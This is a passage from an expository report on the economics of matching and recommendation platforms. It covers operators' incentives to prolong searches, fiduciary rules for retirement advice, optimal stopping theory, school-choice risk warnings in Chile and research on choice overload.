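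Suppose there are two types on each side of the market, high ($\theta = 2$) and low ($\theta = 1$). Each partner gets 4 in a couple of two high types, 2 in a mixed couple, and 1 in a couple of two low types. Total value is greatest when people pair with their own type, and the platform could arrange that in the first round. But suppose also that three low types join for every high type, $\delta$ is close to zero, and the platform can't charge more than 0.5 a round. Gieselmann's formulas then give the following results.

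| | Good matching at once | Most profitable matching |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a high type meets a high type | 100% | 25% |
| Chance that a low type meets a low type | 100% | 50% |
| High type: average rounds, total paid, net gain | 1, 0.5, 3.5 | 4, 2, 2 |
| Low type: average rounds, total paid, net gain | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Income from one high type and three low types | 2 | 5 |

The same couples form in both columns. All the extra income comes from rounds in which a high type meets a low type and declines. The platform can't add more of these rounds, because if high types met each other less often, they would start accepting low types, and low types would stop joining.

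If the platform can set the fee but has to charge everyone the same, it may also create mismatched couples. In the same market, it could charge 4/3 and pair every high type with a low type. Everyone would accept in the first round and income would rise to 5.33, but the total value of the matches on each side would fall from 7 to 6 for every four users.

More data makes this possible. A platform that knew nothing about its users would have to match them at random. Gieselmann proves that, except in coincidental cases, random matching earns the platform less than matching by type.

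It is fair to wonder why a platform would go to this trouble. By charging high types 4 and low types 1 and matching everyone well at once, it would earn 7 in the example, more than by any amount of delay. Gieselmann gives three reasons why it might not:

- Fees may have a ceiling, or be too complicated to tailor to each type. App stores cap in-app purchases, users hesitate to spend large sums online, and most services offer only a few price tiers. Employers on job platforms often pay the same price per click within a given part of the market.
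- Many people would rather look at advertisements than pay. If the advertisements earn enough for the annoyance they cause, an advertising model beats even perfectly tailored fees.
- Some users overestimate how desirable they are. A low type who believes she is a high type turns down other low types, and high types turn her down, so she goes on paying until she leaves for some other reason.

Overconfidence can matter even when it is rare. If 5% of users leave each round for unrelated reasons, an overconfident user stays for about twenty rounds. In the market above, Gieselmann's formula implies that once overconfident users make up only about 2%, the platform does better by lowering the fee for high types and letting the overconfident users keep searching.

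### A monopolist that matches people well

Wittbrodt (2026), in *Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching*, also studies a profit-maximising monopolist but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Users are again high or low types, and the platform can't tell which is which. It offers a menu of options, each combining a pool of candidates with a fee, and users choose among them. Couples bargain over what they produce together and eventually separate. A high-type couple and a low-type couple together produce more than two mixed couples. Under a condition discussed below, the most profitable platform introduces users only to others of their own type, and every meeting leads to a match.

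A seller with a cheap and an expensive version of a product usually makes the cheap one worse, so that customers who can pay more won't buy it. A matching platform can't do this by mixing its pools. To create mismatches in the low types' pool, the operator has to put high types there, and high types want to meet each other. Mixing therefore makes the cheap pool more attractive to high types and lowers the total value of matches, and both effects reduce what the operator earns.

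Low types can still do badly on this platform. Those it serves pay a fee equal to everything they gain from searching, so they are no better off than without it, even though the matching is efficient. The platform may exclude low types if serving them would bring in less than the discount it must give high types to keep them from choosing the cheaper option. If it controls how often people meet, it may also slow the low types' search, which makes the cheaper option less attractive to high types without making their own option worse.

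Wittbrodt's most surprising result is that charging people only while they search, as dating subscriptions do, doesn't make delay profitable in the model. Users pay more per month for a service that ends their search well, so an operator that prolongs the search loses value it could have charged for.

The proof requires low types to be willing to accept each other. Wittbrodt guarantees this with a "no-holdout" condition,

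$$f_{\ell\ell} > \frac{2k}{1+k}\, f_{\ell h}, \qquad k = \frac{m}{2(r+\alpha)},$$

where $f_{\ell\ell}$ and $f_{\ell h}$ are the outputs of a low-low and a mixed couple, $m$ is the yearly rate at which people find a match on a well-sorted platform, $r$ is the discount rate and $\alpha$ is the yearly rate of separation. Since a mixed couple always produces more than a low-low couple, the condition can't hold unless $k$ is below 1.

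That requirement is hard to meet for rare decisions, because their results last. With a discount rate of 5% and 2% of couples separating each year, $k$ is below 1 only if people on a well-run platform still wait more than seven years on average for a partner. For jobs that last five years on average, the wait has to exceed two years. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so good matching may still be the most profitable policy when the condition fails. But Wittbrodt gives examples in which good matching is not the most profitable policy, because low types who hold out for better partners stay single longer and are then available when high types search.

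### Why the models disagree

The three models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about prices. Wittbrodt's operator can charge more when it makes a better match. In Antler and colleagues' model, newcomers pay nothing and everyone who returns pays the same, and in Gieselmann's main cases a ceiling, a single price or reliance on advertising limits what the operator can charge for a good match. In both of these models, the operator earns from the time people spend searching instead. Market power can't explain the disagreement, because all three models assume a monopolist. The platform's knowledge of its users can't explain it either, because Gieselmann's fully informed platform also matches people well if it can charge each type as much as it likes.

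An operator that earns from delay won't necessarily cause it, because a better ranking might let it charge more. When comparing the three-month and six-month users, one should therefore also ask whether users would pay more if the ranking became twice as good. That depends on whether they would notice the improvement. Someone choosing a partner or a degree for the first time probably wouldn't, and she may also misjudge her own prospects, so Gieselmann's assumptions seem closer to the truth for most rare decisions. The most likely exceptions are services whose payer is experienced, such as an employer who hires every month.

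### Competition and reputation

One objection is that users will leave a bad service for a better one. *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2019) offers evidence for and against this. The "price of anarchy" is the total benefit to users under self-interested matching, divided by the greatest total possible.

They ran an experiment with 287 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each player received a slot machine, presented as a planet to mine, whose average payout was available to the software but hidden from the player. In each of ten rounds, players could keep their machine, ask for another, or quit and take 6 cents for every round left. For half of the players, a "fair" algorithm assigned machines to maximise total payouts. For the others, a "selfish" algorithm maximised requests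 for a new machine, using the players' choices to estimate which payouts prompted those requests.

Selfish matching produced at least 50% more requests than fair matching, but players earned up to twice as much under fair matching. The gap in earnings was largest where good machines were scarce. In that market, players under the selfish algorithm earned on average exactly what they would have received by quitting at the start, although the algorithm did not take that amount into account. Yet they were not significantly more likely to quit. Dissatisfied users may therefore stay, so relying on them to leave is risky. The stakes were a few cents and the game took minutes, so we can infer little about real searches for a partner from the sizes of these effects.

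The same paper's case for competition comes from theory and simulation, not from the experiment. Abeliuk and colleagues assume that people never come back after a perfect or worthless match, and come back most often after something in between. If a match of quality $u$ (from 0 to 1) brings someone back to dating with probability $u(1-u)$, a monopolist that maximises how often people return does best with matches of quality 0.5. With competition, a person who returns to dating chooses the same service with probability $u$ and otherwise goes to a rival. By their formula, the most profitable quality is then 0.71 if someone who has left for a rival has a 10% chance of coming back each period, and 0.90 if the chance is 1%.

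The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on users choosing their next service by how good their last match was. People who search only once make no such choice, and people who were disappointed can't easily tell a bad ranking from bad luck. There may also be fewer rivals than there seem to be. Gieselmann points out that Match Group owns Tinder, Hinge, OkCupid and several other dating services, and cites research in which users regarded even Tinder and Bumble as nearly independent products, not substitutes. New services also struggle to attract users, because people don't want to join a matching service before others have.

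Reputation works better when one party comes back often. A company that hires fifty people a year can compare job boards within a year or two and stop paying for the bad ones, which helps applicants who will never make the comparison themselves. But this protects applicants only where they and the employer want the same thing. An employer will notice if new staff leave within a month, but not if they could have found better-paid work elsewhere.

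Published results could give first-time searchers some of what repeat searchers learn from experience. A degree recommender, for example, could report how many of its past users finished the course it had ranked first. Such figures need auditing, since an operator can improve them by attracting students who would have finished anyway.

### Changing what the operator sells

If competition won't align the operator with its users, a different way of paying it might.

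The most direct change is to charge a fee only for lasting matches. In Antler and colleagues' model everyone eventually finds a lasting match, so this fee would bring in the same amount per user however well the platform predicted fit. Better predictions would no longer lower the platform's income, and since users cost money to serve while they search, it would gain by matching them sooner.

Deciding what counts as success is the hard part. Suppose a recruiter receives $2,000 when a candidate signs a contract. Two more months of searching might find her a job worth $5,000 a year more, but the recruiter would earn nothing extra and so has an incentive to press her to sign. Paying half of the fee on signing and half six months later would discourage placements that would soon fail, but the recruiter would still earn nothing extra for finding the better job. Success fees also tempt people to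 hide their success. Two people who meet on a dating service can tell it that nothing came of the date, while someone can check an employer's payroll. Wittbrodt also notes that charging a fee when a match forms makes people less willing to accept a match.

An upfront fee removes the reward for delay, and in theory it can pay for excellent matching. Some people do pay large sums in advance. According to Gieselmann, traditional matchmakers charge more than ten times the $999.99 ceiling on in-app purchases in Apple's store. But once the fee is paid, the operator gains nothing by working hard. Gieselmann avoids this problem by assuming that the platform commits to its matching rule before anyone joins, whereas a real customer has to take the promise on trust. A refund for users who have found nothing after six months would back up the promise, but it would also give the operator a reason to turn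 away people who are hard to match. High upfront fees also exclude anyone who can't afford them, which matters more for jobs and homes than for most products.

If a third party such as an employer or a government funds the recommender, the searcher doesn't have to pay, but the recommender then has a reason to serve the funder's interests. A university that pays a degree recommender for each enrolment wants to fill its courses, including ones that few students would choose with full information. A public employment service has no reason to prolong unemployment, but it will favour whatever job comes first if the ministry judges it by how quickly people stop claiming benefits. The best arrangement probably differs by market. Employers can reasonably pay per hire and hold back part of the fee until the new employee has stayed for a year. Public funding suits degrees and pensions, where governments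 already hold some of the data on results. Dating is the hardest case, because only the couple benefits enough to pay and only they know how the match turned out.

### A duty of loyalty, and who falls outside it

The law can also require the operator to put the user's interests ahead of its own, without changing how the operator is paid. Lawyers call this a duty of loyalty, and someone who owes it is a fiduciary. US law on retirement advice shows how easily this duty can fail to cover rare decisions.

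The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) holds fiduciaries to what Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* (2026) calls high standards of prudence and loyalty, and those who fall short risk lawsuits. Under a 1975 rule, a paid adviser counts as a fiduciary only if they (1) give advice on the value of investments or on buying and selling them, (2) do so regularly, (3) have a mutual agreement or understanding with the client (4) that the advice will be a primary basis for investment decisions, and (5) tailor it to the client's needs.

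The second condition excludes much of the advice that matters most. When they change jobs or retire, many Americans roll over their savings from a workplace plan, the 401(k), into an individual retirement account. This rollover may be the largest financial transaction of their lives, and many make it only once. A broker who recommends it may earn substantial fees if the broker's own firm manages the new account, as the website iAdviser explains. Yet a single recommendation does not count as regular advice. For someone with $400,000 in savings, an account with annual fees 0.75 percentage points higher than the old plan's costs an extra $3,000 in the first year. The rule therefore leaves out many people who ask for advice only once, while protecting clients who see an adviser every quarter and can learn from the results.

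The Department of Labor has been trying to close this gap for over fifteen years, as the law firm Proskauer recounts in *What's Old Is New Again*. The department issued a broader rule in 2016, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018. The court held that a fiduciary relationship rests on trust and confidence, which an ordinary sale lacks. In 2020 the department reinterpreted the old test so that a rollover recommendation could count as regular advice if it began a continuing relationship. A 2024 rule would have applied the highest legal standard of care to one-time rollovers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026).

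That rule never took effect. Two federal judges in Texas suspended it, then struck it down in March 2026 after the department stopped defending it (Mealey's, *With DOL Dropping Opposition, 2024 ERISA Fiduciary Rule Is Vacated*, 2026). The department restored the 1975 test, effective 20 April (IFEBP, *DOL Vacates 2024 Definition of an Investment Advice Fiduciary*, 2026), and said it had no current plans for a replacement rule. According to the retirement-plan company FuturePlan, it also regards its 2020 interpretation of rollover advice as void. In November 2026 the department proposed a new rule for fiduciaries, but Almazora (*DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*, 2026) describes it as a rule about environmental, social and governance funds in workplace plans. The 1975 test therefore still determined who was a fiduciary in late 2026, though brokers must also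 follow separate securities rules on acting in a client's best interest.

A similar duty for recommenders can avoid the regular-basis problem if it depends on the stakes of the decision and how far the user relies on the advice. It would also have to cover the ranker's training objective, because an operator can remove commissions from its ranking formula and still train the ranker to maximise retention, which favours delay.

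In the two-type example from Gieselmann, an operator that chose loyalty to its users and stopped delaying matches would earn 2 instead of 5 for every four users. If serving them cost 3, it would have to raise its fee or close. Loyalty is also difficult to enforce, because a user who searched for two years can't show that the right person was on the service in the first month. Only the operator, or an auditor with its records, can compare what thousands of similar users saw and how long they stayed.

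## How long the user should search

Someone who spends two years on a dating or property service may have seen bad recommendations, or may have had good reason to keep looking. An operator that charges by the month gains from long searches, but rushing every user through could do as much harm as prolonging their searches. Anyone who sets the recommender's objective therefore needs some idea of how long a search should last.

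### When to stop

*Sequential Search* (Acemoglu, 2011) contrasts two models of job search. In the economist George Stigler's model, the searcher decides in advance how many jobs to look at, then takes the best of them. In McCall's model, from *Economics of Information and Job Search* (1970), she looks at jobs one at a time and decides after each whether to keep looking.

Suppose that each option's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that looking at an option subtracts 0.01 from the user's result. The best of $n$ options is worth $n/(n+1)$ on average, so a user who fixes $n$ in advance should look at nine. Her average result is then 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81.

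She can do better by deciding as she goes. If the best option she has found is worth $z$, the next one beats it with probability $1-z$, and by $(1-z)/2$ on average. Another look is worth its cost as long as the product of the two exceeds 0.01, so she should stop once she has an option worth at least the $z$ that solves

$$\frac{(1-z)^2}{2} = 0.01, \qquad z = 1-\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.86.$$

This cut-off is her reservation value, the value at which she is indifferent between taking an option and continuing to search. About 14% of options exceed it, so she looks at seven on average. The option she accepts is worth 0.93 on average, which leaves her with 0.86 after search costs of 0.07.

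A searcher whose cut-off gives her an average of $n$ looks is left with $1 - 1/(2n) - 0.01n$. In this example, searching too little is no safer than searching too long. Searching half as long as she should (3.5 looks) or twice as long (14 looks) leaves her with 0.82. Taking the first option she sees leaves her with 0.49, as does holding out for fifty looks.

How long a user should search also depends on how much effort each look takes. If a recommender cuts that effort to a quarter, the cut-off rises to 0.93 and the average search doubles to 14 looks, but the total effort halves. More looks per user can therefore mean that a service has improved.

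Deadlines also matter if options disappear once the searcher passes them over, as houses and job offers often do. With ten looks left after the current one, her cut-off should be 0.82. It falls to 0.68 with three left and 0.49 with one. If she can go back to earlier options, the cut-off stays at 0.86 until she runs out of new ones to look at.

All of this assumes that she knows how good the available options are, which first-time searchers usually don't. If she believes that options go up to 1 when the best is really 0.9, she keeps the cut-off of 0.86 and needs about 22 looks instead of the 7 she would need with the right cut-off. If the best is really 0.85, she never stops. If she instead believes the best is 0.8 when it is really 1, she stops after about three looks.

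### Which option to look at first

When options differ in risk, the searcher also has to choose the order in which to examine them. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) models the options as closed boxes with unknown prizes and a fee for opening each. Each box has a reservation value, calculated as above, which is the prize in hand that would make the searcher indifferent between stopping and opening that box. The optimal strategy is to open the boxes from the highest reservation value to the lowest, and stop when the best prize found exceeds the reservation values of all the boxes still closed.

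For a box that holds a prize $R$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, and costs $c$ to open, the expected gain over a prize $z$ in hand is $p(R-z)$. Setting this equal to $c$ gives

$$z = R - \frac{c}{p}.$$

Suppose option A pays 100 with probability 0.5, option B pays 240 with probability 0.2, and each costs 10 to inspect. The searcher should inspect B first because its index is 240 − 10/0.2 = 190, while A's is 100 − 10/0.5 = 80, even though A has the higher mean (50 against 48).

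If she starts with B, she stops if it pays and otherwise opens A, and this plan is worth 70 on average. Starting with A is worth 68, even if she makes no further mistakes. As *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) explains for a similar pair of boxes, B is worth opening whatever she finds in A, so if she starts with A she always opens both. Starting with B saves her the second look, worth 10, a fifth of the time, which accounts for the difference of 2.

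That is a small gain for a counterintuitive order, but many people would start with A and be content with 100. Such a searcher gets only 59 on average. If a recommender shows her B first, the same easily satisfied person gets 70, so a good order makes up for her habit of stopping too soon. A recommender that sorts by average value, or by the chance that an option works out, would put A on top. (If she will look at one option and no more, A is the right choice, by 40 to 38.)

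The argument for inspecting risky options first holds only if inspection resolves the risk. A viewing and a survey resolve much of the uncertainty about a house, but an open day resolves very little about a degree, and a student who enrols on the riskier course can't undo the choice if it turns out badly. The index should therefore count only the uncertainty that she can resolve before she commits.

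Weitzman lists other assumptions he considers unrealistic. His searcher doesn't mind risk, can always go back to an earlier option, and learns nothing about one box from opening another. In practice, a person who has seen three flats in a district knows something about the fourth. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, lets the searcher take an option without inspecting it, and finds that the best order and stopping rule can both change. In the example, someone who looks at B first and finds it worthless can take A unseen, which is worth 50 instead of 40. People do accept university places in towns they have never visited, which may be sensible when only one acceptable option is left.

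### The 37% rule

The best-known advice on when to stop comes from the secretary problem. An employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order and must accept or permanently reject each one before seeing the next, knowing only how that applicant ranks against the earlier ones. The employer counts hiring anyone but the best applicant as failure. The best strategy is to reject the first 37% and then accept the next applicant who ranks above all of them.

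To see why, suppose the employer lets a share $x$ go by and the best applicant comes at point $t$, later than $x$. The employer hires that person only if the best applicant before $t$ was among the first $x$, which has probability $x/t$. Integrating over $t$ from $x$ to 1 gives a success probability of $-x\ln x$. This is highest at $x = 1/e$, or about 0.37, where it is also about 37%.

Few life decisions fit these conditions. Almost nobody regards the second-best house in a city as a failure, and most people know something about prices and quality before they start. If the best option is among the first 37%, which happens 37% of the time, the rule leaves the searcher with the last option. With 100 options worth anything from 0 to 1, the rule yields 0.80 on average, whereas passing over only the first nine would yield about 0.90. The rule also ignores the time, effort and money spent searching,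 so it makes the search much too long for someone who merely wants a good option.

### What practice teaches

Most experiments on stopping use some version of this game and usually find that people stop too early. Several earlier studies also found that people did not improve with practice. Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning When to Stop Searching*, suspected that the studies' designs had prevented improvement, because they told players the range of values in advance or kept them from learning it through play.

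In an online game, players opened up to 7 or 15 boxes of money one by one and won only if they stopped at the largest sum. The values came from the same distribution every time, and the website showed players what all the boxes held after each game. In total, 6,537 people played 48,336 games, or about seven each. Players improved quickly and soon won at close to the best possible rate.

Bugbee and Gonzalez (2024), in *Feedback Promotes Learning and Knowledge of the Distribution of Values Hinders Exploration*, tested how much of this depends on feedback. Their 256 participants each played 50 games with ten boxes. Some got no feedback, some were told whether they had picked the largest value, and some were also shown which box held it.

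| Feedback | Boxes opened, first ten games | Boxes opened, last ten games | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 3.77 | 36% |
| Right or wrong | 3.99 | 4.46 | 41% |
| Right or wrong, and where the largest value was | 4.55 | 5.13 | 46% |
| Best possible play | Just under 6 | Just under 6 | 58% |

People who played fifty rounds without feedback learned almost nothing about when to stop. Someone buying a first home is worse off than any of these players, because she chooses once and never learns what the houses she didn't visit were like. Bugbee and Gonzalez also found that people who knew the distribution of values in advance opened fewer boxes (4.19 on average, against 4.57) and won no more often. Publishing market statistics may therefore not be enough to stop people settling too soon.

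Searching was free in both games, apart from the player's time, and this probably affects whether people search too much or too little. In an experiment where exploring had a price, Bouhlel (2019) found that people searched too much when the price was high and too little when it was low. One explanation is that people adjust too little to the cost. If that is right, we can learn little from people's errors on a cheap property app about their errors in a job search that uses up their savings.

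### Families who stopped too early

The best field evidence comes from school admissions. *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues, 2022) studies Chile, where families rank as many schools as they like on a national platform and a central procedure assigns places. Lotteries break most ties at oversubscribed schools. The procedure gives families no reason to misstate their preferences, but they still have to find schools to rank.

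A school added at the bottom of a list matters only if every school above it turns the child down. Suppose a family has listed one school and thinks the child has a 90% chance of getting in, when the real chance is 45%. Another school would be worth 6 to them compared with no place at all, would admit the child with probability 0.8, and would take effort worth 1 to investigate. The family expects a benefit of 0.1 × 0.8 × 6 = 0.48 from investigating it, which is less than the effort, so they stop. The true expected benefit is 0.55 × 0.8 × 6 = 2.64, well above the effort.

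Chile's education ministry surveyed school applicants in 2020, after the deadline but before the results, and 48,929 replied (13% of those it contacted). Applicants who ran any risk of getting no place believed, on average, that they had a 76% chance of getting one. Their true chance averaged 44%. Even those with almost no chance put it at nearly 70%. The most common reason for not adding schools to the list, given by 35%, was that they expected a place at one already on it. Only 17% said they knew a randomly chosen nearby school well.

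The stakes were high, since 89% of applicants said they would be dissatisfied if they got no place, while 69% would have been satisfied with the last school on their list. A shortage of places was only part of the problem, because 42% of places in the average applicant's area were still empty after the first round.

The ministry had seen signs of over-optimism well before this survey, and from 2017 its platform estimated each family's risk of getting no place as they applied. It combined the family's list with other families' applications, simulated the assignment 500 times, and warned anyone whose risk was above 30%. Families just below and just above 30% are nearly alike, but only those above it saw the warning, so comparing the two groups isolates the warning's effect.

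The warning led 21.6% of families to add at least one school. These families cut their risk of getting no place by 15.5 percentage points, or 58%. Across all warned families, most of whom added nothing, the average reduction was 3.3 points. Families who responded also attended schools that raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations more, which Arteaga and colleagues compare to the difference between the schools of poorer and richer children. More than half of the reduction in risk came from schools with places to spare, so most of the gain did not come at another child's expense.

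Other ways of getting families to add schools worked less well:

- In 2016, text messages that encouraged longer lists, but gave no information about risk, raised the share adding a school by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points.
- A message about the general risk of getting no place had about half the effect of a personal one.
- Many applicants had to list at least two schools. Those whom the platform forced to add a second were 10 points less likely to enrol there, if they got a place, than those who had added one voluntarily.

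The last result shows why the length of the list is a risky target, because a rule can make lists longer without making anyone look properly at the schools on them.

The effect was about as large in places that had used the system for three years or more as in places new to it. That makes sense if most families apply only once or twice, because most applicants would then be beginners even where the system is well established. A smaller trial in New Haven, Connecticut, had similar results. The district emailed 740 applicants whose risk was above 50%. Among applicants near that cutoff, the email caused 13.8% to add a school, and those who did cut their risk by 42%. A message without risk information again had no effect.

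These studies measure school places and school quality, but not how the children fared later. Arteaga and colleagues' estimate of the gain to families leaves out the effort of extra searching, and one of the researchers founded the organisation that ran the warnings. Still, families who added schools were no less likely to take up the place they got, which suggests they had not just added schools they didn't want.

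### People who search too long

In Chile, over-optimism shortened the search because families could apply to a school and wait for the answer. Over-optimism can lengthen the search when accepting an option means giving up looking. Suppose a woman has met a man who would marry her and whom she values at 6. If she looks for another month, she will meet someone she values at 9, but the search will lower her welfare by 0.5 on the same scale. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that he will want her, the expected gain seems to be 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so she carries on. If the true chance is 5%, the expected gain is only 0.15 and she should stop.

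*Searching Forever After* (Antler and Bachi, 2019) models a marriage market in which everyone reasons this way. Everyone agrees on who is desirable, and men and women meet at random and marry if both accept. People know how often others accept them on average, but they overlook that the most desirable people are also the choosiest. So they expect to marry better partners, and sooner, than they will. Everyone searches too long except those whom everyone accepts, who judge their prospects correctly.

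Making it easier to meet people then does harm. Suppose that partners' worth is spread evenly between 1 and 2 and that people value the next round 1% less than the present one. By Antler and Bachi's condition, everyone eventually marries if each person has a 10% chance of meeting someone in each round. If the chance is 20%, about 24% of people search forever, and if it is 50%, about 64% do. These figures assume that people also learn whether those they rejected would have accepted them. The people who never marry are in the middle of the range, because each of them rejects everyone who would accept them. If searchers were fully rational, everyone would marry at any of these meeting rates.

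No real market is likely to be as extreme as this model, in which people never draw any conclusion from years of failure or lower their standards with age. Antler and Bachi cite laboratory evidence that people neglect correlations of this kind, but they don't test the model on real searches. Their work therefore shows that over-optimism can prolong a search, but not how often this happens.

People can also search for longer than is best for the group, even when each person makes the best choice for themselves. *Learning in the Marriage Market* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2022) models couples who date to find out whether they are compatible. A compatible couple "clicks" at a random moment and marries, while an incompatible couple never clicks, so each month without a click makes compatibility less likely. If a couple starts with a 50% chance of being compatible, and compatible couples take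 a year on average to click, that chance falls to 27% after a year without a click and to 12% after two. If they still haven't clicked, one of them eventually leaves.

Each partner weighs the drawbacks of dating and the other people they could be meeting, but not the strangers who might have been happy with one of them and can't meet them in the meantime. Couples therefore date for longer than would be best for the group. Antler and colleagues suggest that hiring processes and probationary periods may run too long for the same reason.

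In this model, faster ways of meeting people shorten each relationship and increase the number of partners before marriage. *Search, Dating, and Segregation in Marriage* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2023) finds that very large improvements in search technology lead people to replace partners frequently. Over-optimism can help here. Someone who slightly overestimates how easily she will meet others leaves a doubtful relationship sooner, closer to the time that suits everyone. In Antler and Bachi's model, however, the same belief leads her to reject people she should have married.

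### What the objective should reward

Some people search too long and others stop too soon, so an objective that rewards either long searches or quick exits will do harm in some markets. The objective should be the value of the option the user ends up with, minus the value of the money, time and other chances she lost by searching. In the example with values from 0 to 1, a search of seven looks scores 0.86 on this measure, while searches of one look or fifty score 0.49. The operator doesn't have to decide beforehand which mistake is more common.

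At any point, the recommender can use the same test to decide whether the user should keep searching. It estimates how likely she is to find a better option that she can also get, how much better that option would be, and what she would give up by continuing to search. Using this test, it would have advised many Chilean families to continue and the woman in the dating example to stop. The value of an option is the hardest part to estimate, because the evidence arrives years later.

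The chance of getting an option is much easier to check. In Chile, applications close in early September and families learn the result in late October, so an operator can score the accuracy of its recommender's forecasts within two months. Forecasts needn't be perfect to be useful. The Chilean platform slightly understated the highest risks, but its forecasts were far more accurate than the families' own.

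Showing users their chances suits some markets better than others. Chilean schools break ties by lottery, so a warning that the chances were low was not much of a judgement on the child. A dating service that told users how likely others were to reject them would be judging them, and some would leave. It could instead rank people higher if they are likely to reply, without showing anyone the probability.

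Informing only one side of a market may not be enough, either. Antler and Bachi also consider a case where the women are fully rational and only the men misjudge their chances. The least desirable women then never marry, although they would have if both sides had been equally naive. A job site that gives employers good forecasts and leaves applicants to guess could have a similar problem.

Finally, the operator has to decide whose interests to count. If it considers only the user it is serving, it has no reason to hurry a couple who want another three months to make up their minds. An operator responsible for everyone on the service has some reason to, because other users are waiting to meet one or the other of them. But how much the couple's delay affects those users is known only from models, which is weak justification for pressing anyone to end a relationship.

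## How many options to show

Extra options can't hurt a searcher who follows the reservation rule, because she stops as soon as she finds one that is good enough. In the earlier example, values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each look subtracts 0.01 from her result, and she accepts anything above 0.86. Her average result is 0.81 with six options and 0.86 with 24.

Someone who inspects every option before deciding does worse with the longer list. The best of six options is worth 0.86 on average, and inspecting all six subtracts 0.06, leaving 0.80. The best of 24 is worth 0.96, but inspecting all 24 subtracts 0.24, leaving 0.72. If more than about 38% of users search this way and the rest follow the reservation rule, an operator that must show everyone the same list does better with six options than with 24.

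That comparison assumes the six are chosen at random. If the recommender could pick the best six of the 24, the user who inspects everything would get 0.90. If it could identify the single best option, it should show only that one, and she would get 0.95. A recommender that predicts well can therefore show a shorter list.

In these examples, a longer list takes more time but doesn't affect how well people judge what they see. According to the choice overload hypothesis, however, people facing many options choose worse, feel less satisfied or don't choose at all.

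### From the jam study to the meta-analyses

The psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the best-known evidence in 2000. They set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams in a Californian supermarket. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that 60% of passers-by stopped at the larger display and 40% at the smaller one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. That is about 2 buyers per 100 passers-by with 24 jams and 12 with 6. In a laboratory study, people who chose from 30 chocolates liked their choice less than people who chose from 6 (5.5 against 6.3 on a seven-point scale).

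Later experiments often failed to find the effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12). Results varied more than chance would explain, and the true effect seemed to differ between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.35. Longer lists did harm in some experiments and good in others. When Scheibehenne repeated the jam study with 504 people in a German supermarket, the effect was close to zero.

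Three of the experiments involved choices closer to rare decisions. In two, people chose a hypothetical dating partner, from 4 or 20 candidates in one and from 4 or 64 in the other. In the third, people were offered 6 or 63 mutual funds. All three effects were within 0.1 of zero.

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, reached a different conclusion from 99 observations of 7,202 people. They found more overload under four conditions:

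- The task is difficult, for example because time is short.
- The options are hard to compare.
- People are unsure what they want.
- People mainly want to decide with little effort.

Once they allowed for these conditions, the overall effect was significant.

The two groups had already argued about this in 2010, when Chernev and colleagues objected that an average is uninformative if overload occurs only under certain circumstances. In a 2011 reply, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd excluded the experimental conditions in which people had prior preferences or were short of time, and the average effect rose only to 0.04. Also excluding their own experiments raised it to 0.14, which was still not distinguishable from zero. Participants had no strong prior preferences in 58 of the 63 conditions, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't reliably cause overload. Scheibehenne and colleagues also warned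 that if researchers keep adding requirements for overload to occur, no result could count against the hypothesis.

Both groups accept that overload depends on circumstances, but they disagree about whether anyone can yet predict when it will occur. The sceptics have the better case on prediction. The four conditions are a useful description of where overload has been more common in past experiments, but an operator can't use them to work out how many options to show.

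### Why the results conflict

Experiments on choice overload may conflict because most compare only two list lengths. Zhang and Xu (2021) argue in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* that the conflicting results fit an inverted U, in which satisfaction rises and then falls as options are added, with a peak that differs between people and tasks. If the best number is 8 for a beginner and 30 for an expert, an experiment comparing 6 and 24 options could find that the longer list makes beginners less satisfied and experts more satisfied.

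Another explanation is that the usual test is too weak. It detects overload only if more people choose nothing from the long list than from the short one. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, point out that far fewer people should choose nothing when the list is longer. If 12% of people buy when offered six jams, and liking one jam doesn't make someone more or less likely to like another, about 40% should buy when offered 24. If only 20% did, the long list would have put off half of the expected buyers, but the usual test would count the rise from 12% as a benefit.

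In their own experiment, 1,832 people chose between a default worth 7 points and alternatives whose values were written as sums they had to add up. With all 12 alternatives shown, 22% kept the default, although two alternatives were worth more. With only one or two shown, an average of 71% kept it, but in 55 of these 78 small sets nothing was worth more than the default. The usual test compares these two rates, so it would have found no overload. Judging by people's choices from the small sets, though, only about 10% would have kept the default with all 12 shown if there were no overload. There were signs of overload even when the number of alternatives rose from one to two.

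Dean and colleagues designed the task to cause overload, so the experiment doesn't show how common overload is elsewhere. Overload in their sense also doesn't prove that a shorter list would be better. About two-thirds of the time, a random pair of alternatives would have contained nothing better than the default, so people who saw all 12 had more to gain even though they chose imperfectly.

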